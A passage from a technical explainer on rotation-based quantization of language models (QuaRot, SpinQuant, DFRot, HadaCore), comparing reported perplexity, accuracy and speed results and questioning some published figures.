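| 4 | 8.37 | 6.10 | 4.14 | 3.79 |
| 6 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 3.36 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 16 (original) | 5.47 | 5.47 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

With round-to-nearest at 6 bits, average task accuracy was 69.42% for the 7B model and 77.21% for the 70B model, both within half a percentage point of the original models. At 4 bits, the rounding method made a large difference for the 7B model, whose accuracy was 58.26% with round-to-nearest and 65.64% with GPTQ.

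Ashkboos and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 is more sensitive to quantization than Llama 2, but do not explain why. At 4 bits, QuaRot raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 6.14 to 8.16 and that of Llama 3 70B from 2.86 to 6.66. The larger model lost more, the reverse of the pattern in Llama 2, and dropped from 79.94% to 69.21% in average task accuracy. Giving each group of 128 numbers its own step size reduced the perplexities to 7.36 and 5.51, still well above those of the unquantized models.

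Microsoft's Phi-3-mini also degraded more than Llama 2 did. Its perplexity rose from 6.35 to 7.85 at 4 bits and to 6.58 at 8 bits, though its task accuracy was unchanged at 8 bits.

### Rounding the cache further

The cache tolerates fewer than 4 bits. Ashkboos and colleagues left weights and activations at 16 bits and varied the precision of keys and values separately:

| Key bits | Value bits | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
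| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16 | 5.47 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.51 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.68 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.75 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.06 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.23 | 4.13 |

Keys need more precision than values. Storing the 7B model's cached keys in 2 bits raised perplexity by 2.59, compared with 0.28 for its values.

Giving each coordinate its own step size also handles outliers in the keys well, because they stay in the same coordinates from token to token. The hardware allows this because the model converts cached keys back to 16 bits before multiplying. Jokar describes two methods that do this without rotation, KVQuant and KIVI. KVQuant rounds the keys before the position encoding, which would otherwise mix pairs of coordinates. It also uses unevenly spaced levels and keeps about 1% of the values in 16 bits. With 2 bits for the rest, it raises a small model's perplexity by less than half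 a point, much less than QuaRot does at this precision.

### Speed and memory

Ashkboos and colleagues measured speed on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, using a single layer because the whole model didn't fit at large batch sizes. When the layer processed prompts of 2,048 tokens, QuaRot was 1.97 to 2.16 times as fast as the 16-bit version for Llama 2 7B, and 3.16 to 3.33 times as fast for Llama 2 70B. During text generation, QuaRot reduced memory use by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9, close to the factor of 4 expected from using 4 bits instead of 16.

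They also timed individual matrix multiplications with and without an online transform. These are the times in milliseconds for 2,048 tokens:

| Matrix size | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with transform | Added by transform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1.043 | 0.370 | 0.409 | 11% |
| 5,120 × 5,120 | 1.418 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 19% |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 3.696 | 0.997 | 1.084 | 9% |
| 11,008 × 4,096 | 2.569 | 0.749 | 0.798 | 7% |
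| 13,824 × 5,120 | 3.983 | 1.063 | 1.142 | 7% |
| 28,672 × 8,192 | 12.450 | 2.881 | 2.911 | 1% |

Ashkboos and colleagues report an overhead of at most 7%. That is right for the last three rows, which have the shape of W_down, but the overhead is 9% to 19% for the square matrices, which have the shape of W_out. The overhead for a whole layer is smaller because the other five matrices need no online transform on their inputs. Even the slowest case is more than twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

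A 4-bit cache can slow generation for a single user. With 2,048 tokens of context and heads like those of Llama 2 7B, one attention step took 0.71 milliseconds at 16 bits and 1.16 at 4 bits. The transforms caused 0.13 milliseconds of the difference, and packing and unpacking the cache caused most of the rest. With 32 sequences at once, reading the cache from memory takes up more of the time, and the 4-bit version was faster, at 1.25 milliseconds compared with 2.10.

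Rotation also saves time by letting more numbers share a step size while keeping the result accurate enough. With a separate step size for every group of 128 numbers, the GPU must interrupt each sum of products to rescale, instead of rescaling once at the end. Jokar notes that the rescaling runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, where one operation takes about as long as fifty 4-bit operations on the cores built for matrix multiplication.

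These gains depend on the GPU. The RTX 3090 multiplies 4-bit integers in its matrix hardware, but NVIDIA's later H100 doesn't, and the H100's successors multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers instead. Jokar also cites tests of QServe, which combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. Even on an A100, which supports 4-bit integers, QServe processed 2.5 to 2.9 times as many tokens per second as Atom and QuaRot, which round activations to 4 bits.

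### The cost of online rotations elsewhere

Measurements on laptops confirm that fused rotations don't slow generation. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) compares quantized versions of Llama 3 8B on a MacBook Air. The version without rotation generated 18.33 tokens per second, and three versions with different fused rotations generated between 18.25 and 18.40. Online rotations do slow generation. Liu and colleagues ran the same model on an older MacBook Pro and measured 58.9 milliseconds per token with only fused rotations and 63.9 after adding online ones.

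Online rotations would require far more computation without a fast Hadamard algorithm. *HadaCore* (Agarwal, Astra et al., 2024) estimates that if an 8-bit version of Llama 2 7B multiplied by full rotation matrices at 16 bits, the linear layers would need 110% of the computation of the unquantized model, which would more than cancel the gain from quantization.

HadaCore adapts the fast algorithm to modern GPUs. The usual algorithm adds and subtracts pairs of numbers, so it can't use the GPU's matrix-multiplication hardware, which is about eight times as fast as the general-purpose cores. HadaCore replaces four rounds of these additions and subtractions with one multiplication by a 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix. To transform 256 entries, it arranges them in a 16 × 16 square, multiplies by this matrix, swaps rows and columns, and multiplies again. For larger sizes, it combines blocks of 256 in the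 same way.

This takes at least twice as many arithmetic operations but less time, partly because the GPU's threads exchange data less often. HadaCore typically ran at 1.1 to 1.4 times the speed of Dao AI Lab's fast library on an A100 and 1.0 to 1.3 times on an H100, with peaks of about 3.5 times on both.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked that the faster routine is accurate enough. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with attention in 8-bit floating point on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The model scored 65.38% at 16 bits and 64.40% with 8-bit attention. Adding rotations to 8-bit attention raised the score to 65.09% with HadaCore and 65.45% with the older library. Rotation can recover only about a point here because 8-bit attention lowers the score by only that much.

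Transforming smaller blocks reduces the computation further, as *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) explains. If 4,096 entries are split into blocks of 128, for example, the transform takes 7 rounds instead of 12, but an outlier spreads over only 128 entries.

### Rotation in inference software

llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers, rotates its attention cache. Its founder, Georgi Gerganov, merged the change around April 1, 2026 (ggerganov (2026), in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization*). A few days later he extended it to models that mix full-attention layers with layers that attend only to recent tokens (ggerganov (2026), in *kv-cache : support attention rotation for heterogeneous iSWA*).

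In llama.cpp, the code in *llama-kv-cache.cpp* rotates the cache by default when the user chooses a quantized cache and the head size is a multiple of 64. An environment variable turns rotation off. Each rotation uses a plain Hadamard matrix, without random signs, that is its own inverse. The code handles keys and values separately, so if the user quantizes only the keys, it rotates only the keys.

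Users of llama.cpp choose the cache's precision when they start the program, so it can't rely on a model file with rotated value weights. It applies rotations at run time that QuaRot would fuse into the weights, which lets it work with existing model files. Despite the title of Gerganov's change, the cache code doesn't rotate the residual stream.

Microsoft's ONNX Runtime also has code for a rotated 4-bit cache. It applies a Hadamard transform, rounds each entry to a level from a lookup table, and converts the numbers back inside the attention routine.

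LLM Compressor, which prepares quantized models for the widely used server program vLLM, supports rotations in the style of both QuaRot and QuIP. In August 2025 it offered only the fused rotations R1 and R2, according to Red Hat's *llm compressor 070 release recap* (2025). The project has since added an option for R3, but vLLM's *Attention Quantization in LLM Compressor* warns that the server doesn't fully support it yet. Red Hat's commercial product also supports both styles, according to the company's *Supported model compression workflows*.

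For QuIP-style rotations, vLLM uses HadaCore at run time. vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy* reports that a test run of Llama 3.2 1B with 4-bit weights took 0.440 seconds without rotation, 0.449 with HadaCore, and 1.292 with ordinary matrix multiplication. By default the software rotates only the input side of each weight matrix, because the developers found that rotating the output side was slow and didn't improve accuracy.

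DeepSeek-V3.2 has a small module that scores earlier tokens to choose which ones the model will attend to. In DeepSeek's reference code, this module runs in 8-bit floating point with a Hadamard transform, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2* page. NVIDIA's version, in *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v32.layers*, also includes the transform and uses ordinary matrix multiplication if the fast Hadamard library is missing.

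However, Jokar examined 4-bit models released in 2025 and 2026 and found that the leading mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, don't rotate their 4-bit weights. Their developers instead give each small group of weights its own step size, keep sensitive matrices at higher precision, and in some cases apply rounding during training.

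## SpinQuant: training the rotation

QuaRot picks the rotation of the residual stream at random, so quantizing the same model twice can give two models of different quality. Liu and colleagues measured the difference by rotating Llama 2 7B in 100 random ways and rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits each time. The best rotation beat the worst by 13 percentage points in average accuracy on reasoning tasks when they drew from all orthogonal matrices, and by 6 points when they drew only randomized Hadamard rotations. Without rounding, all of these models would give the same output, so the differences come entirely from how each rotation affects the rounding error.

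The 13- and 6-point gaps are between the best and worst of 100 draws, so typical draws differ by less. In a related test on the same model, the standard deviation was 2.8 points for random orthogonal matrices and 1.0 for Hadamard rotations. This roughly matches the gaps, since 100 draws from a Gaussian typically span about five standard deviations. If the scores are Gaussian, about two-thirds of Hadamard rotations should fall within one point of the average. SpinQuant trains the rotation by gradient descent, and the trained rotation beat the best random one of either kind.

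### Two trained rotations and two fixed ones

SpinQuant trains only two of the four rotations, R1 for the residual stream and R2 for the values within each head. Because both are fused into the weights, they can be any orthogonal matrices without slowing the model down. Each layer has its own R2, which all heads in that layer share. In Llama 2 7B, R1 and the R2 matrices together have 17.3 million entries, equal to 0.26% of the number of weights in the model.

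SpinQuant keeps R3 (for queries and keys) and R4 (for the feed-forward hidden vector) as fixed Hadamard rotations. Both run online, and a trained matrix would lack the structure that makes the Hadamard transform fast. In Llama 2 7B, a trained R4 would take about 121 million multiplications per token in every layer, 2.7 times as many as W_down.

Liu and colleagues test one version with only R1 and R2 and another with all four rotations. The first version changes only the model's weights, so existing software can run it. The second needs software that applies R3 and R4 at run time. *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (2026), a study of 2-bit quantization on a Polish language model, notes that this requires a custom inference engine.

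### The loss that training minimizes

QuIP's proxy loss measures the error in one layer's output. SpinQuant instead uses the loss of the whole quantized model:

minimize L_Q(R1, R2 | W, X) over orthogonal R1 and R2

W is the model's weights, which stay frozen, and X is the calibration text. L_Q is the model's log perplexity on X, computed while the model rounds its numbers in the rotated coordinates. Each training step estimates how small changes to the entries of R1 and R2 would change L_Q.

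Rounding makes this difficult because a rounded number stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, which would give no training signal. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as having a slope of 1 when computing gradients. Liu and colleagues' gradient formula does this, and *Activation Denoising* (2026) used the same estimator to train its own SpinQuant-style rotations.

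It may seem odd that there is any gradient, since rotation doesn't change the model's output. Consider a single matrix multiplication, where the quantized model computes round(xR) · round(RᵀW). If R changes by a small amount dR, the result changes by about

x dR · round(RᵀW) + round(xR) · dRᵀ W

Without rounding, this is x(dR Rᵀ + R dRᵀ)W. The bracketed expression is the change in RRᵀ, which is zero because RRᵀ always equals I. With rounding, the two terms no longer cancel, and the remainder depends only on the rounding errors. Training can therefore reduce the damage from rounding, but it can't change what the model would compute at full precision.

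### The Cayley update

Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient G from R, and the result is generally not orthogonal. SpinQuant uses Cayley SGD, a method that Li, Fuxin and Todorovic published in 2020, which multiplies R by another rotation:

R′ = (I − (α/2)Y)⁻¹ (I + (α/2)Y) R, where Y = ½(RGᵀ − GRᵀ)

The step size is α. (Liu and colleagues print Y with the opposite sign, but small steps would then raise the loss.)

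Transposing Y flips its sign, which makes the factor in front of R orthogonal. With A = (α/2)Y, the factor is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and its transpose is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. These matrices can be multiplied in any order, so the factor times its transpose is I.

The vector (7, 1) from the earlier example shows one step in full. Start with R = I and let the loss be the first entry of xR, which is the larger one. That entry is 7R₁₁ + R₂₁, so G has rows (7, 0) and (1, 0), and Y has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0). With α = 4/3:

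1. (α/2)Y has rows (0, 1/3) and (−1/3, 0).
2. I + (α/2)Y has rows (1, 1/3) and (−1/3, 1).
3. I − (α/2)Y has rows (1, −1/3) and (1/3, 1). Its inverse is 0.9 times the matrix in step 2.
4. Multiplying the inverse by the matrix in step 2 gives R′, with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

This is the 37-degree rotation from the earlier example, which turns (7, 1) into (5, 5). The step size was chosen to give exactly this result. In general, if (α/2)Y has rows (0, t) and (−t, 0), the step rotates by 2 arctan t.

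Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would give a matrix with rows (0.3, 0) and (−0.1, 1), which turns (7, 1) into (2, 1). The loss falls further, from 7 to 2, but only because the matrix shrinks the vector. A model with this matrix would no longer compute the same function.

Inverting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at every step would be slow. But the update also satisfies

R′ = R + (α/2)Y(R + R′)

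so one can start with a guess for R′, insert it on the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeat. According to Liu and colleagues, a step then takes about twice as long as ordinary gradient descent. The result is very close to orthogonal. After 100 steps on an 11-billion-parameter model, *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* reports an orthogonality error of 0.000057.

### Data and training time

Liu and colleagues trained on 800 samples from WikiText-2 for 100 steps, starting with α = 1.5 and reducing it steadily to zero. With round-to-nearest at W4A4KV4, random Hadamard rotations gave Llama 2 7B an average perplexity of 8.2. Training lowered this to 6.6 after 10 steps and 6.2 after 100, and another 100 steps did not lower it further.

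Training on 128 samples instead of 800 also gave 6.2. The choice of text mattered little too, with average task accuracy at 64.0% after training on WikiText-2 and 64.3% after C4, a collection of web pages. SliceGPT, by contrast, depends heavily on its calibration text.

Training the rotation took 13 minutes for a 1-billion-parameter model, 25 minutes for Llama 2 7B, 30 minutes for Llama 3 8B and up to 3.5 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. An earlier version of the paper gave 1.25 hours for Llama 2 7B and about 12 hours for the 70B models, on eight A100 GPUs.

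Other groups' measurements also vary. *Activation Denoising* reports that training rotations for Llama 3 8B with 3-bit weights took 73 minutes on an H200 GPU. *SpectrumQuant*, which proposes a competing method, reran SpinQuant's public code on A6000 GPUs and measured 0.41 GPU-hours for Llama 2 7B, but 46.4 GPU-hours and 219 GiB of memory for Llama 2 70B. QuaRot rotates the 70B model in 5 minutes.

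### Leaving the weights to GPTQ

SpinQuant can round the weights with either round-to-nearest or GPTQ. When they plan to apply GPTQ after training the rotation, Liu and colleagues keep the weights at 16 bits during training and round only the activations and cache. GPTQ compensates for errors in the weights but not in the activations, so training can focus on fitting the rotation to the activations.

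For Llama 2 7B at W4A4KV4, a rotation trained on rounded activations alone gave much better results after GPTQ than one trained on rounded weights and activations. Accuracy was 64.0% instead of 60.9%, and perplexity was 5.9 instead of 6.8.

A rotation trained on rounded weights did better with round-to-nearest (61.5%, with a perplexity of 6.2) than with GPTQ. Training may have fitted the rotation to the errors that round-to-nearest makes, which differ from GPTQ's.

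### Accuracy with and without online rotations

Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight tasks that test common sense, reading and science knowledge. The table compares SpinQuant with only the fused rotations R1 and R2 and with all four, using GPTQ for the weights:

| Model | 16 bits | W4A8KV8, fused only | W4A8KV8, all four | W4A4KV4, fused only | W4A4KV4, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
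| Llama 2 7B | 66.9% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.3% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.9% | 55.7% | 55.8% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.9% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 52.6% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 69.4% | 70.2% | 52.4% | 68.6% |

With all four rotations at W4A4KV4, Llama 2 7B lost 2.9 points. LLM-QAT, an earlier method that retrains the weights themselves, reached only 44.9% on the same model. GPTQ without rotation reached 36.8%, close to the 35% or so expected from random guessing.

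Online rotations hardly matter with 8-bit activations, but they are essential with 4-bit activations, where models lost between 7.6 and 18.6 points without them. Most of this loss comes from leaving out R4. When Liu and colleagues kept the cache at 16 bits, R3 could not help, but the online rotations still raised Llama 3 8B's score from 51.9% to 65.8%.

The online rotations add little time on a fast GPU. In a test of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit floating-point numbers on H100 hardware, they increased the time per generated token by 3%, from 9.85 to 10.15 milliseconds.

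Llama 3 8B, quantized to 3-bit weights and 8-bit activations, scored 65.5% with SpinQuant and 51.4% with GPTQ alone. Liu and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU's exam questions. It scored 49.3% before quantization. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it scored 43.4% using round-to-nearest and 47.3% using SpinQuant. None of these tests measures whether a model can still retrieve a fact from a long text.

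### Trained and random rotations compared

To isolate the effect of training, Liu and colleagues also ran SpinQuant with random Hadamard matrices in place of the trained R1 and R2. These are the average accuracies at W4A4KV4:

| Model | Rotations used | Random Hadamard | Trained R1 and R2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | R1 and R2 | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All four | 58.4% | 60.5% |
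| Llama 3 8B | R1 and R2 | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | All four | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | R1 and R2 | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral 7B | All four | 52.4% | 68.6% |

On the two Llama models, training the rotations raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Adding the online rotations helped much more, raising accuracy on Llama 3 8B by 13.9 points even with random rotations.

Training starts from a random Hadamard matrix, but it doesn't have to. Liu and colleagues also started from random orthogonal matrices on Llama 2 7B, using round-to-nearest at W4A4KV4:

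| Starting rotation | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random orthogonal | 48.3% | 61.5% | 18.2 | 6.3 |
| Random Hadamard | 58.7% | 61.5% | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Training removed the 10-point gap between the orthogonal and Hadamard starting rotations. It also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 2.7 to 0.8 points for the orthogonal start and from 1.0 to 0.3 points for the Hadamard start.

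It is well established that Hadamard matrices work better than other random orthogonal matrices before training. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos and colleagues) found that Llama 2 7B at 4 bits had a perplexity of 6.10 with Hadamard matrices and 7.45 with random orthogonal matrices. *DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) attributes the difference to the few tokens with massive activations. The advantage depends on rounding the activations. When Liu and colleagues rounded only the weights, the two kinds of random rotation scored 62.5% and 62.4%.

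*ReSpinQuant* (2026) trains a separate rotation for each layer of Llama 3 8B with the same Cayley method, and found that the trained matrices barely differ from the initial Hadamard matrix. This result and the similar accuracy from both starting points suggest that many rotations work well and that training finds one near its starting point.

### The 16.2-point gain on Mistral 7B

One of SpinQuant's main findings is that trained rotations improve accuracy by up to 16.2 points over random ones. The largest gain, from 52.4% to 68.6%, is in the last row for Mistral 7B.

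The 52.4% is probably a copying error, because it matches the score one row above, for the trained version without online rotations. The two entries also match in the results with a 16-bit cache, at 52.7%. The paper's appendix lists 52.7% and 52.4% for Mistral 7B only under the trained version without online rotations, and has no results for random Hadamard rotations.

The number is also implausible. If it were correct, adding online rotations to random rotations would have raised accuracy by only 0.9 points on Mistral 7B, compared with 8.8 on Llama 3.2 3B and 13.9 on Llama 3 8B.

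The reruns in *SpectrumQuant* provide a separate check. They use GPTQ at W4A4KV4, five random seeds per method, and a slightly different set of eight tasks:

| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot | SpinQuant | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.7% | 59.7% | 59.2% | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 63.2% | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.1% | 68.7% | 68.6% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5% | 59.7% | 61.4% | +1.7 |
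| Mistral 7B | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.2% | +0.8 |

On Mistral 7B, training gained less than one point. The 16.2-point figure therefore doesn't count as evidence for training. Without the suspect row, the largest gain over random Hadamard rotations in Liu and colleagues' table is 3.3 points.

In the reruns, training the rotation improved accuracy on Llama 3 8B by about as much as Liu and colleagues found, but not on any Llama 2 model. This may be partly because GPTQ leaves less room for improvement. QuaRot's accuracy on Llama 2 7B varied by only ±0.36 points across seeds, compared with the 1.0 that Liu and colleagues measured for random Hadamard rotations with round-to-nearest.

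The reruns also include DartQuant, which trains rotations on a simpler loss computed from calibration activations, without training through the whole model. It scored 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than SpinQuant on all five models, and for Llama 2 70B it took 3.7 GPU-hours, compared with 46.4 for SpinQuant. Computing the full quantized model's loss may therefore not be worth the extra compute.

### Comparison with QuaRot on Llama 3

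Liu and colleagues report their largest advantage over QuaRot on Llama 3 70B. The table gives average accuracy at W4A4KV4, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | Weight rounding | 16 bits | QuaRot | SpinQuant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | Round-to-nearest | 69.6% (6.1) | 58.6% (10.9) | 64.1% (7.8) |
| Llama 3 8B | GPTQ | 69.6% (6.1) | 63.3% (8.0) | 65.5% (7.3) |
| Llama 3 70B | Round-to-nearest | 74.5% (2.8) | 41.3% (92.4) | 70.1% (4.1) |
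| Llama 3 70B | GPTQ | 74.5% (2.8) | 65.1% (20.2) | 69.3% (5.5) |

With round-to-nearest quantization, QuaRot left the 70B model almost useless, while SpinQuant kept it within 4.4 points of the original. Liu and colleagues attribute QuaRot's poor result to the noise that a random rotation introduces. Using GPTQ instead recovered much of QuaRot's accuracy but slightly lowered SpinQuant's.

With GPTQ, SpinQuant's lead over QuaRot on Llama 3 70B may be much smaller than this table suggests. Ashkboos and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.66 for QuaRot on that model, while the table gives 20.2. Using their figure reduces SpinQuant's lead from about 15 points to about 1. The two papers nearly agree on the 8B model (8.16 and 8.0). Different settings or an unlucky rotation could explain the discrepancy on the 70B model. Ashkboos and colleagues report no round-to-nearest result for the 70B model,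 so their paper can't confirm or contradict the collapse.

On Llama 2, the published perplexities of SpinQuant and QuaRot are much closer. SpinQuant's are 5.9, 5.3 and 3.8 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, at most about 0.2 below QuaRot's. These differences aren't due to training alone, because SpinQuant also rounds activations asymmetrically, placing its 16 levels between the smallest and largest value instead of evenly around zero. In a separate test with GPTQ on Llama 2 7B, asymmetric rounding lowered perplexity from 6.0 to 5.9 and raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

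## Why some rotations work better than others

Different kinds of random rotation spread an ordinary token's outliers about equally well. They differ mostly in how they affect the few tokens with massive activations, whose vectors consist almost entirely of one or two huge entries. A random orthogonal matrix makes such a vector look Gaussian, which can be harder to round than the original. A Hadamard matrix turns a single spike into entries of equal magnitude, which round almost perfectly.

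### From crest factor to rounding error

Rounding to evenly spaced levels with step size s leaves an error between −s/2 and s/2. If the errors spread evenly over that range, their average square is s²/12. At 4 bits the step size is M/7, where M is the vector's largest absolute entry, so the average squared error is M²/(12 · 49) = M²/588. Dividing by the average squared entry gives

relative rounding error ≈ C²/588

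where C is the crest factor. Jokar derives the relation for any number of bits. At 8 bits, 193,548 replaces 588, so the same vector has an error 329 times smaller.

The formula's predictions were fairly close to the measured errors in Jokar's example, which uses 15 numbers drawn from a Gaussian and one outlier. The crest factor of these 16 numbers is 3.7, which predicts an error of 2.3%, and the measured error was 1.9%. A Hadamard transform lowered the crest factor to 1.9, for a predicted error of 0.6% and a measured one of 0.7%.

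The formula fails when the entries don't spread over several steps. A vector with a single nonzero entry among 4,096 has a crest factor of 64, so the formula gives an error of about 700%. The true error is zero, because the nonzero entry lies exactly on the highest level and the others are already zero. A vector whose entries are all 3 or −3 also rounds without error. If one large entry makes the step so wide that all the others round to zero, the error is their share of the vector's squared length, which can't exceed 100%.

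Real quantizers also differ from the one in the formula. QuaRot sets the range to 90% of the largest entry and clips anything beyond it. Asymmetric rounding fits 15 steps between the smallest and largest entries, which changes the 588 in the formula to 675 if those entries are equal in size and opposite in sign.

### Two kinds of rotation, two kinds of token

A random orthogonal matrix sends any vector in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. You can draw such a direction by taking d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to the right length. When d is large, the rescaling factor barely varies, so the entries behave like independent Gaussians. The largest of 4,096 such entries is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero. That makes the crest factor about 3.8 and the relative error about 3.8²/588, or 2.5%, for every token.

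A randomized Hadamard matrix also produces roughly Gaussian entries if many input entries are of similar size. If the input has only one nonzero entry, all the output entries have the same magnitude, so the crest factor is 1. More generally, if the input has k nonzero entries, the output's crest factor is at most √k.

The table gives calculated errors for two tokens, each with 4,096 coordinates. The first has six outlier coordinates, each 20 times the standard deviation of the rest. In the second, one coordinate accounts for 99% of the squared length. The remaining coordinates are Gaussian in both tokens.

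| Rotation | Token with six outliers | Token that is almost one spike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38% | 1% |
| Random orthogonal | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Randomized Hadamard | about 2.5% | 0.3% |

Both rotations greatly reduce the rounding error for the first token. For the second token, rounding without rotation loses only the small entries, which hold 1% of the squared length. A random orthogonal rotation makes that error 2.5 times as large. The Hadamard rotation spreads the spike evenly across all entries, and the other entries add only a small Gaussian variation, so the rotated vector has a crest factor of about 1.4.

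Tokens with massive activations often have more than one spike. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations are in two coordinates. A Hadamard matrix turns two spikes a and b into entries of only two sizes, |a + b|/√d and |a − b|/√d. The larger size lies on the highest quantization level, but the smaller one usually falls between two levels, so the rotation helps less than it does with a single spike.

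### Measurements on Llama models

In QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues compared random orthogonal matrices with Hadamard matrices by changing only the fused rotation and keeping the online Hadamard transforms. At 4 bits, Hadamard matrices lowered perplexity by 1.35 points more than random ones on Llama 2 7B, but by only 0.44 more on the 13B model and 0.28 more on the 70B model.

Xiang and Zhang traced the gap between random orthogonal and Hadamard rotations to tokens with massive activations. They measured the 4-bit rounding error of each token's vector at the input to a feed-forward block. For most tokens, both rotations reduced the error by similar amounts. For tokens with massive activations, the error was small without rotation, but the random orthogonal matrix increased it greatly, while the Hadamard matrix reduced it slightly.

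They then kept only those tokens in 16 bits, often fewer than one in a thousand, and rounded the activations of all the others to 4 bits. These are the perplexities on WikiText-2 at W4A4KV4:

| Model | Random orthogonal | Hadamard | Random orthogonal, massive tokens in 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens in 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B | 6.68 | 6.37 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
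| Llama 2 13B | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

The gap between the two rotations disappears, which is strong evidence that these tokens cause it. With 8-bit activations, both rotations already gave Llama 3 8B the same perplexity, 6.52, as one would expect if the rounding error is hundreds of times smaller.

The results also suggest that the massive tokens matter far more than their number or rounding error would indicate. By the formula, a random orthogonal rotation gives every token about the same relative error. Yet on Llama 3 8B, whose original perplexity is 6.14, keeping the massive tokens in 16 bits removed 62% of the increase in perplexity from quantizing with a random orthogonal rotation. With the Hadamard rotation it removed only 18%, so most of the increase there comes from rounding the weights, the cache and the ordinary tokens.

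### DFRot's weighted loss

Keeping some tokens in 16 bits complicates the arithmetic, so Xiang and Zhang looked for a rotation that suits both kinds of token. Their method, DFRot, minimizes

average of |xR − round(xR)|² over ordinary tokens + γ² · average of |xR − round(xR)|² over massive tokens

where γ sets how much the massive tokens count. Values of γ between 50 and 200 worked well, which gives a massive token's error 2,500 to 40,000 times the weight of an ordinary one's. Equal weights made Llama 2 13B worse. Fitting the rotation to the massive tokens alone hurt three of the models, because it increased the error of ordinary tokens.

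DFRot starts from a Hadamard matrix and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the rotation R fixed and round every rotated token. Call the matrix of rounded tokens N.
2. Keep N fixed and find the rotation that brings the original tokens X closest to N.

The second step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖XR − N‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖N‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀN)

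Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation maximizes tr(RᵀXᵀN). The singular value decomposition of XᵀN is AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ΣBᵀRᵀA). The matrix BᵀRᵀA is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when they all equal 1, which happens when R = ABᵀ. To include the weights, DFRot multiplies the rows of X and N that belong to massive tokens by γ.

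The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to cluster centers and moving the centers. Unlike in k-means, the loss isn't guaranteed to fall in every round, because each new rotation changes the largest and smallest entries, which set the quantization grid.

DFRot uses no gradients and needs only one passage of 2,048 tokens. A hundred rounds took 8 minutes for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on one A100 GPU and less than 90 minutes for 70-billion-parameter models. The choice of passage hardly mattered. With five passages and a 16-bit cache, the perplexity of Llama 3 8B stayed between 7.74 and 7.79.

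At W4A4KV4, DFRot gave Llama 3 8B a perplexity of 7.91, compared with 8.20 for the Hadamard rotation and 7.82 when Xiang and Zhang kept massive tokens in 16 bits. On Llama 3 70B, DFRot lowered perplexity from QuaRot's 6.02 to 5.03, but on Llama 2 70B it raised perplexity slightly.

The gains on MMLU's exam questions were small. With a 16-bit cache, DFRot scored 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points higher than QuaRot on four models. All four still scored 5.7 to 10.6 points below their 16-bit versions. The smallest gain was on Llama 3 8B, whose perplexity had clearly improved.

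DFRot can also start from a random orthogonal matrix. It improves more from this start than from a Hadamard matrix, but the final result is always worse, which is not the case with SpinQuant's gradient training.

### Choosing the signs of a Hadamard rotation

Hadamard rotations also differ among themselves, depending on their signs. Narita and Sato (2026), in *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, analyzed a simplified case in which K outlier coordinates have the same values for every token, none larger than L. They proved bounds on the square of the largest entry that these outliers can produce after rotation:

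| Signs | Bound | Holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
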